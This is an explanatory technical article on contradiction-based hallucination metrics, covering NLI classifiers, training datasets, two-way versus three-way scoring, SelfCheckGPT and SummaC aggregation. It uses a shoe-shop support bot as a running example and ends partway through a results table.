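# Contradiction-based hallucination metrics: scoring whether an answer disagrees with its source

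## What it means for an answer to contradict its source

A contradiction-based hallucination metric is an automatic score for text written by a large language model (LLM). A second model compares the text with the source it should be based on, and the score gets worse when the two disagree. Developers use these metrics to test chatbots and summarisers and to monitor them in public use.

The most common setting is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step fetches passages from a knowledge base and the model uses them to answer a user's question. *Detecting hallucinations with LLM-as-a-judge*, by Biswas and Vernier, describes a detector that the monitoring company Datadog sells for this setting. The detector takes the question, the context (the retrieved passages) and the answer. In other settings, the context is a document to summarise or a reference answer from a test set.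 All of these are source contexts, the texts that an answer is checked against.

Suppose a shoe shop runs a support bot, and a customer asks about returning a pair of shoes. The search step fetches three documents:

1. "Shoes can be returned within 30 days for a full refund"
2. "Return shipping costs $5"
3. "The store is open from 9 to 6 on weekdays"

The bot answers: "You can return the shoes within 30 days. Return shipping is free. The refund arrives within three working days. You will get a text message when it is processed."

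This answer makes four claims, where a claim is one factual statement small enough to judge by itself. Each sentence here contains exactly one claim, which is rarely true of real answers.

Comparing strings of characters is a poor way to check an answer against its source. OpenAI's *Custom LLM as a Judge to Detect Hallucinations with Braintrust* (2024) gives the example of a bot that tells customers they can return items within 30 days, when the correct answer is "within 30 days of purchase". A string-distance measure marks the bot wrong because it omits "of purchase". Metrics therefore use a second model to check the answer, either a natural language inference (NLI) classifier or an LLM judge. An NLI classifier is trained to decide whether one text implies another, rules it out, or does neither. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade another model's output.

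### Faithfulness and factual correctness

The word "hallucination" has changed its meaning. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces it to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to its source sentence. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) applied it to any summary containing text that the document does not support, even if that text is true. Once models began answering questions without a source document, many researchers used it for fluent text that is factually wrong.

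Researchers still don't agree on a definition of hallucination. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five large conferences and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. Kim and colleagues want to restrict the word to confident wrong answers, which would exclude cases where a model admits it does not know.

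The terms "faithful" and "factually correct" are narrower and more useful. An answer is faithful if its source context supports every claim in it. An answer is factually correct if its claims are true of the world, whether or not the source context contains them. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) make much the same distinction in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, and warn that some authors treat the source itself as the "fact", which makes the two terms mean the same thing.

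An example from Liu and colleagues shows that being faithful to a source is different from being true. A model is given a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London, and is asked where Holmes lives. The reply "221B Baker Street" is faithful to the passage but false, since Holmes never existed. If the model instead replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address, it tells the truth but is unfaithful to the passage. Liu and colleagues expect a summarisation researcher to call this second reply a hallucination, and a researcher who works on questions without documents to disagree.

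An answer can also be true and unfaithful without conflicting with anything. Maynez and colleagues examined summaries of a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, who had just become the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. One model's summary placed the election in 2016. That is the right year, but the article never mentions it; the model had picked it up in training. The BBC's own summary contained the same addition. Maynez and colleagues call this a factual hallucination and think it acceptable where it makes for a better summary. (The same model also renamed the candidate "Zac Goldwin", so its summary as a whole was false anyway.)

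### Three relations between a source and a claim

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, give a compact notation for all this. Let R be the source context and c a claim. There are three possibilities:

- **R entails c**, written R ⊨ c. The source states or implies the claim, so the claim is supported. The first document entails that the customer can return the shoes within 30 days.
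- **R entails not-c**, written R ⊨ ¬c. The claim cannot be true if the source is true, so the claim is contradicted. The second document rules out free return shipping.
- **R entails neither.** The source leaves the matter open, so the claim is unsupported. The shop's documents promise a full refund but give no time for it, and they do not mention text messages at all.

Most confusion about these metrics starts with the difference between "not entailed" and "contradicted". Valjakka and colleagues stress that "R does not entail c" is strictly weaker than "R entails not-c". The first holds for both the free shipping and the text message, while the second holds only for the free shipping. A checker that tests only whether the source entails a claim therefore returns "no" for both and cannot separate them. A checker that tests only whether the source contradicts a claim returns "no" for both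 the text message and the 30-day limit, so it cannot separate a claim the documents don't address from one they establish.

The three relations are mutually exclusive only if R is consistent. Retrieved passages sometimes disagree, in which case R can entail both a claim and its negation.

With this notation, Valjakka and colleagues write the two properties as tests on a whole answer. The faithfulness test fails an answer if R does not entail at least one of its claims. The factual-correctness test fails an answer if R contradicts one of its claims, or if one of its claims is a specific, checkable detail (a name, a date, a number) that is false. The second test needs knowledge from outside R, and their human annotators were free to consult Wikipedia and the web. Take the question "What is the capital of France?", with the one-word reference answer "Paris":

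| Answer | Faithfulness test | Factual-correctness test | Does the reference contradict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | pass | pass | no |
| "Paris, the capital of France" | fail | pass | no |
| "Paris, founded in 1887" | fail | fail | no |
| "Lyon" | fail | fail | yes |

A contradiction check can detect only what is in the last column, which matches neither test. It misses the invented founding date because the reference, "Paris", contains no date for the answer to contradict.

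Contradiction in this field is also looser than contradiction in logic. Valjakka and colleagues define it as a direct conflict with what the reference asserts, and do not require a formal negation. The two texts must still be about the same thing to conflict. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of one sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic, which contradict each other only if they describe the same boat. If readers never assume that two sentences describe the same event, only general statements can contradict each other, but if they always assume it, a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment contradicts one about someone's lunch. In the shop example, "free" conflicts with "$5" because both sentences are about the same shop's return shipping.

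### The labels of natural language inference

The NLI task has the same three-way structure. A model reads a premise and a hypothesis and chooses one of three labels, which Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) define in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. *Entailment* means the hypothesis is necessarily true whenever the premise is true, *contradiction* means it is necessarily false whenever the premise is true, and *neutral* means neither condition applies. To check an answer, one uses the source context as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis, so the labels correspond to supported, contradicted and unsupported. Swapping the two can change the label. The shop's first document entails that shoes can be returned within 30 days, but that claim does not entail the document, which also promises a full refund.

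An NLI classifier learns its labels from sentence pairs that people wrote using definitions that did not require logical necessity. Bowman and colleagues showed crowdworkers a photo caption and asked them to write three more: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the examples were animals outdoors (true), puppies chasing a stick (might be true) and pets sitting on a couch (false). The workers could use the caption and "what you know about the world". A classifier trained on such data therefore learns what a sensible reader would conclude, which is somewhat more than what follows by logic alone.

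When five people labelled the same pair, they all chose the same label in 58% of cases. Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. Unsupported claims fall in the neutral class, so people agree least about the boundary that is most important for interpreting a hallucination score.

Some NLI systems use two classes instead of three. For one set of tests, Bowman and colleagues merged contradiction and neutral into a single class, "nonentailment". A classifier with only entailment and nonentailment can detect that a claim lacks support, but not whether the source contradicts it.

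### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Research papers often use another pair of terms, "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination, which only sometimes mean "contradicted" and "unsupported."

Maynez and colleagues classified hallucinations by where the wrong material came from. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material in the document, and an extrinsic one adds material from outside it. One of their models called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". The error is intrinsic because Khan and the office of mayor both appear in the article. But they say only that the article does not confirm the claim, so in the terms above it is unsupported rather than contradicted.

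Two years later, a survey by Ji and colleagues redefined the two types by how the output relates to the source. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when a summary gives 2021 as the year the first Ebola vaccine was approved and the source gives 2019. An extrinsic hallucination is one the source can neither support nor contradict, such as a statement that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine when the source doesn't mention China. Valjakka and colleagues use the same definitions, and add that an extrinsic hallucination is not necessarily false, since whether a claim is in the source and whether it is true are separate questions.

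The definitions changed again in *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for LLMs. It counts an output as intrinsic if it is inconsistent with the input, which includes content that the input merely fails to support, and as extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the model's training data. The bot's promise of a refund within three working days is extrinsic under the definition in Ji and colleagues (2022) but could well be intrinsic under the 2025 one. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) concludes that differences in results across these benchmarks partly reflect differences in definitions. "Contradicted" and "unsupported" are safer terms, because a rate of "intrinsic hallucinations" means little unless the reader knows which definition was used.

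### What the two kinds of metric count

A contradiction metric is a score that only contradicted claims, or contradicted source documents, can worsen. A support metric is a score that any claim without support worsens. On the shop's answer they come out far apart:

| Claim | Relation to the source | NLI label | Contradiction metric | Support metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns within 30 days | supported | entailment | no error | no error |
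| Free return shipping | contradicted | contradiction | error | error |
| Refund within three working days | unsupported | neutral | no error | error |
| Text message about the refund | unsupported | neutral | no error | error |
| **Errors** | | | **1 of 4** | **3 of 4** |

Developer tools use the name "hallucination" for both kinds of metric. In Mastra's *Hallucination Evaluation*, documentation for a developer framework, an answer with two contradicted statements out of four scores 0.5, so the shop's answer would score 0.25. The judge prompt in Comet's *Hallucination* forbids both contradicting the context and adding new information to it, so three of the bot's four claims would fail. DeepEval's *Hallucination* is a contradiction metric that counts source documents instead of claims. Its documentation says it tests whether a model "generates factually correct information", but checking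 for contradictions can't establish that. Eom and Biswas, in *Detect hallucinations in your RAG LLM applications with Datadog LLM Observability*, explain that Datadog customers can choose to flag contradictions, unsupported claims, or both.

Research definitions divide in the same way. Maynez and colleagues count any unsupported span as a hallucination. Liu and colleagues sort claims into true, false and unknown relative to a stated reference, and call an answer a hallucination only if it contains a false claim. So two people can run a "hallucination" metric on the same answer, get 25% and 75%, and both be right by their own definitions.

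Both kinds of metric assume that the source context is correct. Biswas and Vernier state this assumption explicitly and treat checking the context as a separate problem. Eom and Biswas rely on it when they say that contradicted claims are probably false. DeepEval advises against using its hallucination metric on a live RAG system because the retrieved passages may be too noisy to serve as ground truth. Liu and colleagues want every evaluation to state its conflict policy, the rule for which source takes precedence when sources conflict.

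If the shop made return shipping free last week and nobody updated the second document, the bot's claim about shipping is true, but both metrics still count it as an error. Neither metric would flag a bot that repeated the old $5 charge.

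## Scoring one sentence with an inference classifier

The simplest contradiction score compares one passage of source context with one sentence of the answer. Take the shop's document "Return shipping costs $5" and the bot's sentence "Return shipping is free." An NLI classifier scores this pair in four steps:

1. A program joins the two texts into one input, with the source passage as the premise and the answer sentence as the hypothesis.
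2. The classifier outputs three numbers called logits, one per label: z_e for entailment, z_n for neutral and z_c for contradiction. A logit can be any positive or negative number, and a higher one favours its label.
3. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all three exponentials, so the results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.
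4. The metric keeps the probability of contradiction:

> p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_n) + exp(z_c))

Suppose the logits for the shipping pair are -1 for entailment, 0 for neutral and 4 for contradiction. (These numbers are invented, like the other logits in this section.) The exponentials are 0.37, 1 and 54.6, which add up to about 56, so the contradiction probability is 54.6/56, or 0.98. Only the differences between the logits matter, so adding 10 to all three would leave every probability unchanged.

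The order of a classifier's outputs or inputs can make the score wrong without causing an error message. Sample code on the Hugging Face page for *DeBERTa-v3-base-mnli* reads the outputs as entailment, neutral, contradiction, while the page for *nli-deberta-v3-large* gives the order as contradiction, entailment, neutral. A program that expects the first order but loads the second model will report the neutral probability as the contradiction score. Input order also matters because some classifiers expect the hypothesis first.

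A softmax probability of 0.98 also doesn't mean that 98% of pairs with that score are contradictions. Valentin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs*, first adjusted the scores of several detectors to match error rates in labelled examples. When they skipped this step, performance dropped on most of their datasets and measures.

### What the training data count as a contradiction

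A classifier's idea of contradiction comes from the sentence pairs in its training data. Four datasets are common: SNLI, MNLI, ANLI and VitaminC.

SNLI (the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus) contains about 570,000 sentence pairs that Bowman and colleagues built from photo captions. Its main convention is that both sentences in a pair describe the same scene. If the caption is "A dog is lying in the grass", a worker can assume that the photo shows one prominent dog and write a false sentence about that dog. This convention produces some surprising labels. For the premise "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people" and the hypothesis "A man is driving down a lonely road", all five annotators chose contradiction, because a road with a crowd on it isn't lonely. But nothing in the two sentences places the car and the man on the same road, and *PropSegmEnt* (2022) points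 out that the label would probably be neutral without the same-scene assumption.

The Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI), by Williams and colleagues, has 433,000 pairs and extends the method to ten kinds of text, including government reports, telephone calls and fiction. Workers read a line of text and wrote a sentence that was "definitely incorrect about the situation or event in the line". This instruction again ties both sentences to one situation. Williams and colleagues expected this to work less well for abstract writing than for photos, but after some piloting their annotators agreed about as often as SNLI's.

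In MNLI's development set, 48% of pairs with a negation are contradictions, compared with about a third of pairs overall. Williams and colleagues suspected that their baseline models were using negation as a clue. A classifier trained on MNLI could therefore give an answer sentence containing "not" a higher contradiction score than its meaning justifies.

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) introduced ANLI, a deliberately harder dataset whose premises are passages of several sentences. Each writer received a passage and a target label, and tried to write a hypothesis that a classifier would get wrong. Other people then checked the examples it got wrong. Over three rounds, the researchers retrained the classifier on the new data. The classifier RoBERTa, trained on all of ANLI's training data plus SNLI, MNLI and a fact-checking dataset, correctly labeled 93% of SNLI's test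 pairs but only 54% of ANLI's, where guessing gives 33%.

Some ANLI contradictions depend on reading the passage as a complete list. One passage defines a melee weapon as a weapon for hand-to-hand combat, by contrast with ranged weapons. The hypothesis that melee weapons are good for both kinds of combat is labelled a contradiction, although one of the three people who checked it chose neutral. Similarly, the shop's third document gives opening hours "from 9 to 6 on weekdays". If the bot says that the shop is also open on Saturdays, a reader who takes the document as complete will see a contradiction, while a stricter reader will find the claim unsupported. ANLI gives a classifier training examples that favour the first reading.

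VitaminC comes closest to the task of checking an answer against a document. In *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) collected Wikipedia edits that changed a fact and asked annotators for claims that one version of the sentence supports and the other refutes. One edit raised the total sales of the Toyota Prius from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. The claim that Toyota sold fewer than 5 million is supported before the edit and contradicted after it. Where an edit allowed no explicit contradiction, the annotators used the label "not enough information", which corresponds to neutral.

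The two versions of a sentence are nearly identical, so a classifier has to detect the one detail that changed, just as a metric has to distinguish "$5" from "free". Schuster and colleagues first trained a model only on FEVER, an older set of claims with Wikipedia evidence. When they swapped the evidence for a version that called for a different verdict, the model changed its verdict in 56% of cases. Adding VitaminC to the training data raised this to 86%.

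### When two sentences concern different things

The same-scene convention is harmless when a person has written the hypothesis about the premise. In a RAG system, the answer and the retrieved passage may be about different things, because the search step can retrieve passages about another product, person or year. For example, it might retrieve a page from the same shop that says boots can be returned within 14 days. That page doesn't conflict with the bot's answer that shoes can be returned within 30 days, but a classifier that treats both texts as describing the same purchase may label them a contradiction.

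In *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested how often this happens. They took claims from FEVER and VitaminC, retrieved ten Wikipedia passages for each, and ran an NLI classifier on every sentence. Even on pages about a different subject, the classifier predicted contradiction much more often than entailment.

They then built a benchmark, RefNLI, from sentences on the wrong pages that the classifier had labelled as entailment or contradiction. The researchers read 1,143 of these pairs themselves and judged 905 to be neutral, 66 to be real contradictions and 37 to be real entailments. The other 135 were ambiguous, usually because it was unclear whom or what the source sentence referred to. For example, one claim dated Sabbir Khan's debut as a director to 2001, and the retrieved sentence said only that "he" made his directorial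 debut in 2009. If "he" is Khan, the two conflict. In a clearer error, the classifier labelled a claim about coal in Wales as contradicted by a sentence about deposits of rare-earth elements, which don't include coal.

Next, Chen and colleagues trained the language model T5-large on different datasets and tested each version on RefNLI. Precision is the share of predicted contradictions that were real, and recall is the share of real contradictions that the model found.

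| Training data | Precision on contradictions | Recall on contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 8.4% | 93.9% |
| MNLI | 10.9% | 93.9% |
| ANLI | 19.0% | 90.9% |
| VitaminC | 19.6% | 83.3% |
| All four plus FEVER | 15.8% | 92.4% |
| None of these: Gemini 1.0 Ultra, prompted with eight examples | 36.8% | 59.1% |

These figures are not error rates to expect in normal use. The researchers chose only pairs that an NLI classifier had already labelled as entailment or contradiction, so the benchmark contains many pairs that such classifiers get wrong. This choice may also make Gemini look better by comparison, because it is a general-purpose LLM that probably makes different mistakes. The comparison between training sets is more informative, because every model was tested on the same pairs. Training on SNLI, which has a strict same-scene rule, gave the lowest precision of the four datasets in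 the table. Chen and colleagues note that ANLI arguably enforces the rule least, but they don't claim that this explains its better result.

They also tried deleting training pairs labelled entailment or contradiction whose two sentences shared few words, because they suspected that many of those labels depended on the same-scene assumption. Precision on contradictions rose from 15.8% to 20.3%, while recall fell from 92.4% to 84.8%. Filtering helped a little, but most of the false contradictions remained.

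Pronouns cause the same trouble inside an answer. The bot's last sentence is "You will get a text message when it is processed." If that sentence is scored alone, nothing in it shows that "it" means the refund. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) lists unclear reference among the reasons human annotators, too, split between neutral and contradiction.

### Keeping or dropping the neutral class

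Even when the classifier correctly favours neutral, the final score depends on what the metric does with the neutral logit. The softmax above includes it, so strong evidence for neutral pushes the contradiction probability down. This is the three-way score. Some detectors leave the neutral logit out and normalise over the other two. The best known is the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales published in 2023. It computes:

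> two-way score = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c))

SelfCheckGPT's released classifier has no neutral output. According to Hugging Face's *DeBERTa-v3 (large) fine-tuned to Multi-NLI (MNLI)*, its developers trained it on all three labels and then removed the neutral one.

The choice hardly matters for most supported and contradicted sentences, but it matters a great deal for unsupported ones. The shop's documents never mention a text message, so a good classifier should give that claim a high neutral logit. The last two rows of this table differ only in having the entailment and contradiction logits swapped.

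| Sentence | Entailment logit | Neutral logit | Contradiction logit | Three-way score | Two-way score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 4 | 0 | -1 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Contradicted | -1 | 0 | 4 | 0.976 | 0.993 |
| Unsupported | -1 | 4 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.73 |
| Unsupported, logits swapped | 0 | 4 | -1 | 0.007 | 0.27 |

In both unsupported rows, neutral has a probability of 97.6%. The two-way score measures only how the remaining 2.4% is split between entailment and contradiction. In the third row, contradiction has 1.8 of those 2.4 points, or 73%. With a cut-off of 0.5, the two-way score flags this sentence and passes the one below it, although the classifier gives both the same probability of being neutral.

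The connection between the two scores is exact:

> three-way score = (1 - neutral probability) × two-way score

The two scores therefore agree when the neutral probability is near zero and differ more as it grows. The two-way score depends only on z_c minus z_e, which is 1 in the third row and -1 in the fourth.

There is little reason to trust that difference when neutral dominates, because ordinary training on a neutral pair penalizes the classifier only according to the probability it gives to neutral, regardless of how the rest is split between the other two labels. The difference may still hold some information, such as a faint hint of conflict, but a user who sees only 0.73 can't tell whether it comes from an unsupported sentence or from a real choice between entailment and contradiction. Logits of 0 for entailment, -5 for neutral and 1 for contradiction also give a two-way score of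 0.73, but in that case the three-way score is 0.73 too.

The worked example for SelfCheckGPT's classifier has this problem. In the premise, the footballer Kyle Walker will stay on as Manchester City captain after reports about his private life. The hypothesis is that he "has a personal issue". The classifier outputs 0.708 for entailment and 0.292 for contradiction. Many readers would call the pair neutral, but we can't tell from these two numbers whether the classifier also leaned toward neutral.

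By this report's definitions, the two-way score is not strictly a contradiction metric, because an unsupported sentence can worsen it. It isn't a dependable support metric either, because other unsupported sentences still score well. The three-way score is a contradiction metric, so it can't reliably distinguish unsupported sentences from supported ones. It gives the supported sentence 0.007 and the unsupported sentence 0.018, which are practically the same.

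Some detectors use the logit difference directly. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) subtracts the entailment logit from the contradiction logit. This difference ranks pairs in the same order as the two-way score. The detector compares two answers from the same model, with a phrase such as "It must be" added to the prompt for the second. It also puts the question in front of each answer before classifying the pair, which at least gives the two texts a common subject.

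### SelfCheckGPT compares a model with itself

SelfCheckGPT also compares answers from one model, and it uses no source context. The user asks the model the same question several times, with random sampling so that the answers can differ. One answer is then tested against the others. In the NLI version, each of the other answers is a premise and each sentence of the tested answer is a hypothesis. A sentence's score is its average two-way score over all the premises. The idea is that a model will keep repeating a fact it has learned, whereas invented details will change from one sample to the next and contradict each other.

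In 2023, Manakul and colleagues tested several versions of SelfCheckGPT on passages that GPT-3 had written about people from WikiBio, a dataset of Wikipedia biographies. They labelled the passages by hand for factual accuracy. SelfCheckGPT was considerably better at detecting false sentences than baselines that used the probabilities GPT-3 had assigned to its own words. Its scores for whole passages also matched the human judgements more closely.

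A year later, Valentin and colleagues tried the NLI version on TriviaQA, with answers from the small open model Mistral-7B. With ten extra samples per question, it classified 80% of the answers correctly, the best result of any single method. Asking Mistral directly whether an answer was true gave 75%. GPT-3 and Mistral-7B are now far behind the leading models, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

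SelfCheckGPT's results also provide limited evidence about checking an answer against a source. The method uses disagreement between samples as a sign that a model is unsure, but a model can consistently make a claim that its documents do not contain. If the shop's bot promises a text message in every sample, the method does not flag the promise. If most samples say that return shipping is free but the tested answer correctly says it costs $5, the method flags the correct answer.

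Valentin and colleagues argue that inconsistency between samples is neither necessary nor sufficient for a hallucination. In their example, a user asks for a lunch recipe, and one sample describes a tomato soup while another describes a quinoa salad. The instructions conflict, but neither recipe contains an error.

The classifier's task is also easier in SelfCheckGPT. All the samples answer the same question, so they are usually about the same person or event, as in the classifier's training data, while retrieved passages often are not. SelfCheckGPT also averages the two-way score over many samples, which can smooth out some of its arbitrary variation. A sentence checked against a single source passage gets only one score, so that variation remains.

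Even so, other work has also used the two-way formula. In *Can LLMs replace Neil deGrasse Tyson?*, Bajpai, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) used it to score a model's explanations of difficult science questions against resampled explanations from the same model.

Other detectors keep the neutral class and report one minus the three-way contradiction probability, so that a high score is good. Valentin and colleagues tested one that compares the answer with the model's input, and it was not the best method on any of their four datasets. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025) applies the same idea to resampled answers, under the name "non-contradiction probability". *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) runs the classifier twice on each pair, swapping premise and hypothesis, and averages the two results. A classifier can give different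 scores for the two orders, even though logical contradiction is symmetric.

Detectors with the same name can use different formulas. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, includes one called "SelfCheckGPT-NLI" that uses the three-way probability instead of the original two-way score. If every sample gave the text-message sentence logits of -1, 4 and 0, its score would be 0.73 with the original formula and 0.018 with *OpenHalDet*'s.

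## From sentence scores to a score for a whole answer

An NLI classifier scores one passage against one sentence, but most checks involve several of each. The shop has three documents and the bot's answer has four sentences, which makes twelve pairs. Most classifier-based metrics turn these pairs into a single number in four steps:

1. A program splits the source context into passages and the answer into sentences.
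2. The classifier scores every pair. The results form the pair matrix, a table with one row per passage and one column per sentence.
3. The program reduces each column to one number, the score for that sentence.
4. It reduces the sentence scores to one number for the whole answer.

With invented contradiction probabilities, the shop's pair matrix might look like this:

| | Returns within 30 days | Free return shipping | Refund within three working days | Text message |
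|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document 1 (returns) | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Document 2 (shipping) | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Document 3 (opening hours) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| **Column maximum** | **0.05** | **0.95** | **0.10** | **0.08** |

### Combining the passages

For a support metric, the natural way to reduce a column to one score is to take its maximum, because one passage that establishes a claim is enough, even if all the others are about something else. An average would lower a supported claim's score whenever the search step fetched an irrelevant passage.

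One passage can also be enough to contradict a claim, and here too an average would hide it. If the shipping sentence scores 0.95 against one passage and 0.01 against 49 others, the average is only 0.03. But the maximum has a cost, because it picks up the classifier's worst mistake. Suppose the classifier wrongly reports a contradiction for 2% of unrelated pairs, and its mistakes are independent. With 50 unrelated passages, the chance of at least one false alarm is

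> 1 - 0.98^50 = 0.64

A four-sentence answer has 200 pairs, which raises the chance to 98%. To keep it below 5% for a single sentence, the classifier would need an error rate of about 0.1% per pair. The true figure is lower than 64% because errors are correlated, and a classifier that misclassifies a sentence against one passage will often do so again with a similar passage. The figure still grows with the number of passages.

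Taking the maximum picks up false entailments in the same way, but these cause missed errors rather than false alarms. Chen and colleagues found that off-topic sentences produced contradictions much more often than entailments, so false alarms are probably the bigger problem.

One remedy is to compare each sentence with fewer passages. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) describes a method that retrieves the K source sentences most similar to each summary sentence, scores only those, and keeps the highest score. With K = 5 and the same 2% error rate, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 10%. But the most similar sentences are not always the relevant ones. In *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*, Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022) check a contract against the claim that confidential information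 includes only technical information. A similarity search returned clauses about using and disclosing confidential information, which neither support nor contradict the claim. Ranking the clauses by contradiction probability instead found the clause that defines confidential information as "any information of whatever form".

The maximum works better when all the passages are about the same subject. In each of 824 tests, Schuster and colleagues changed a fact in one sentence of an English Wikipedia introduction, then compared each of its sentences with introductions to the same topic in ten other languages, translated into English. When they ranked the sentences by their strongest contradictions, the altered one came first in 68% of cases, compared with 17% for a random order. False alarms also matter less with ranking than with a fixed cut-off, because the real error still comes first if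 it scores higher.

### Combining the sentences

The shop's four sentence scores are 0.05, 0.95, 0.10 and 0.08. Their mean is 0.295 and their maximum is 0.95. A cut-off of 0.5 flags the answer if applied to the maximum, but not if applied to the mean.

The mean roughly measures how much of the answer conflicts with the source. Here one sentence in four does, and the mean of 0.295 is close to that fraction. The maximum indicates whether anything in the answer conflicts with the source. A developer comparing two versions of the bot may prefer the mean, but a shop that wants to block every answer with a wrong price needs the maximum.

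The mean also depends on the length of the answer. If the bot adds sixteen harmless sentences that score 0.05 each, the mean drops to 0.10, even though the customer still gets the wrong shipping price. A mean of 0.295 doesn't show that any one sentence is wrong either, since four doubtful sentences that score 0.295 each would give the same mean. The maximum avoids both problems, but each extra sentence adds another chance of a false alarm.

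### SummaC

*SUMMAC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) used the pair matrix to revive NLI-based checking of summaries. In earlier, unsuccessful attempts, researchers had given NLI classifiers a whole document as the premise and a whole summary as the hypothesis. In one such test, the classifier correctly judged whether summaries were consistent with their documents only 52% of the time, little better than guessing.

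Laban and colleagues thought whole documents and summaries were too long for classifiers trained on sentence pairs. In their example, a classifier compared a three-sentence summary with a four-sentence document and gave an entailment probability of 0.91, although the document did not support the summary's last sentence. When they instead scored each summary sentence against each document sentence, the highest entailment probabilities were 0.98 for the first summary sentence, 0.99 for the second and 0.04 for the unsupported one.

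They built two versions of SummaC. Both measure support, so a high score is good:

- **The zero-shot version** needs no extra training. It takes the maximum of each column and then the mean of the maxima, which gives 0.67 in the example. Without the bad sentence, the score would be 0.985.
- **The convolution version** looks at the whole column, because a maximum can rest on a single classifier mistake. It sorts the column's probabilities into 50 equal bins and counts how many fall into each. A small trained layer turns the counts into a sentence score, and the program averages these scores. The layer learned its weights from 10,000 documents and summaries, some with errors that a program had inserted.

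To test them, the researchers combined six datasets of news summaries with human labels: CoGenSumm, XSumFaith, Polytope, FactCC, SummEval and FRANK. They reduced all the labels to "consistent" and "inconsistent". The share of consistent summaries ranged from 7% to 91% across the datasets, so the researchers measured balanced accuracy, which gives the two classes equal weight. Random guessing scores 50% on this measure.

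The convolution version averaged 74.4% and the zero-shot version 72.1%. The best earlier method, QuestEval, averaged 69.4%. It generates questions and compares the answers found in the document and the summary. The convolution version's score varied widely by dataset, from 62.7% on Polytope to 89.5% on FactCC.

In *Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries*, Glover, Fancellu and colleagues (2022) report that they could not reproduce the zero-shot figure. They learned from Laban and colleagues that its cut-offs had come from the test data. Choosing cut-offs that way usually makes a result look better than it is.

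The zero-shot tests are still useful for comparing ways to reduce the matrix. Replacing the maximum over document sentences with a mean cut balanced accuracy from 72.1% to 62.8%. The choice mattered less over summary sentences. The strict option for a support score is the minimum, which judges a summary by its worst sentence. It scored 68.8%. On the same benchmark, Schuster and colleagues found the minimum slightly better than the mean (73.5% against 73.3%), but they used a different classifier and an extra step that re-evaluates the best evidence.

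### How finely to split the texts

Granularity is the size of the pieces that the program compares. Laban and colleagues tested several sizes with the zero-shot version and two classifiers:

| Source pieces | Summary pieces | Trained on MNLI | Trained on MNLI and VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | Full text | 56.4% | 72.1% |
| Full text | Sentence | 57.4% | 73.1% |
| Two sentences | Sentence | 71.2% | 72.5% |
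| Sentence | Sentence | 70.3% | 72.1% |
| Sentence | Full text | 58.7% | 68.4% |

Splitting made a large difference for the classifier trained only on MNLI, but almost none for the one also trained on VitaminC. The combination in the last row should be avoided because a single source sentence rarely supports a whole summary. The source pieces should be at least as large as the answer pieces.

Glover and colleagues also found that how well a full-document premise works depends on the classifier. With a classifier trained on MNLI and VitaminC, using the full document as the premise for each summary sentence gave 76.4%, slightly better than the 75.1% for sentence pairs. With a RoBERTa model trained on MNLI, the full document gave only 58.8%, against 74.3% for sentence pairs. Splitting summary sentences into smaller statements did not improve their results.

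The software that finds sentence boundaries can also affect the score. Many articles in FRANK have no space after a full stop. Glover and colleagues show a four-sentence passage that the language toolkit NLTK treated as one sentence but spaCy, another toolkit, split correctly. A user who means to compare sentences may therefore be comparing paragraphs.

### What contradiction scores add

SummaC normally uses only entailment probabilities. Laban and colleagues also trained the convolution version on other combinations of the three NLI labels, and compared the results for three classifiers:

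| Labels used | VitaminC and MNLI | ANLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 74.4% | 69.2% | 72.6% |
| Contradiction | 72.5% | 69.2% | 72.6% |
| Neutral | 71.2% | 55.8% | 66.4% |
| Entailment and contradiction | 74.0% | 70.2% | 73.0% |

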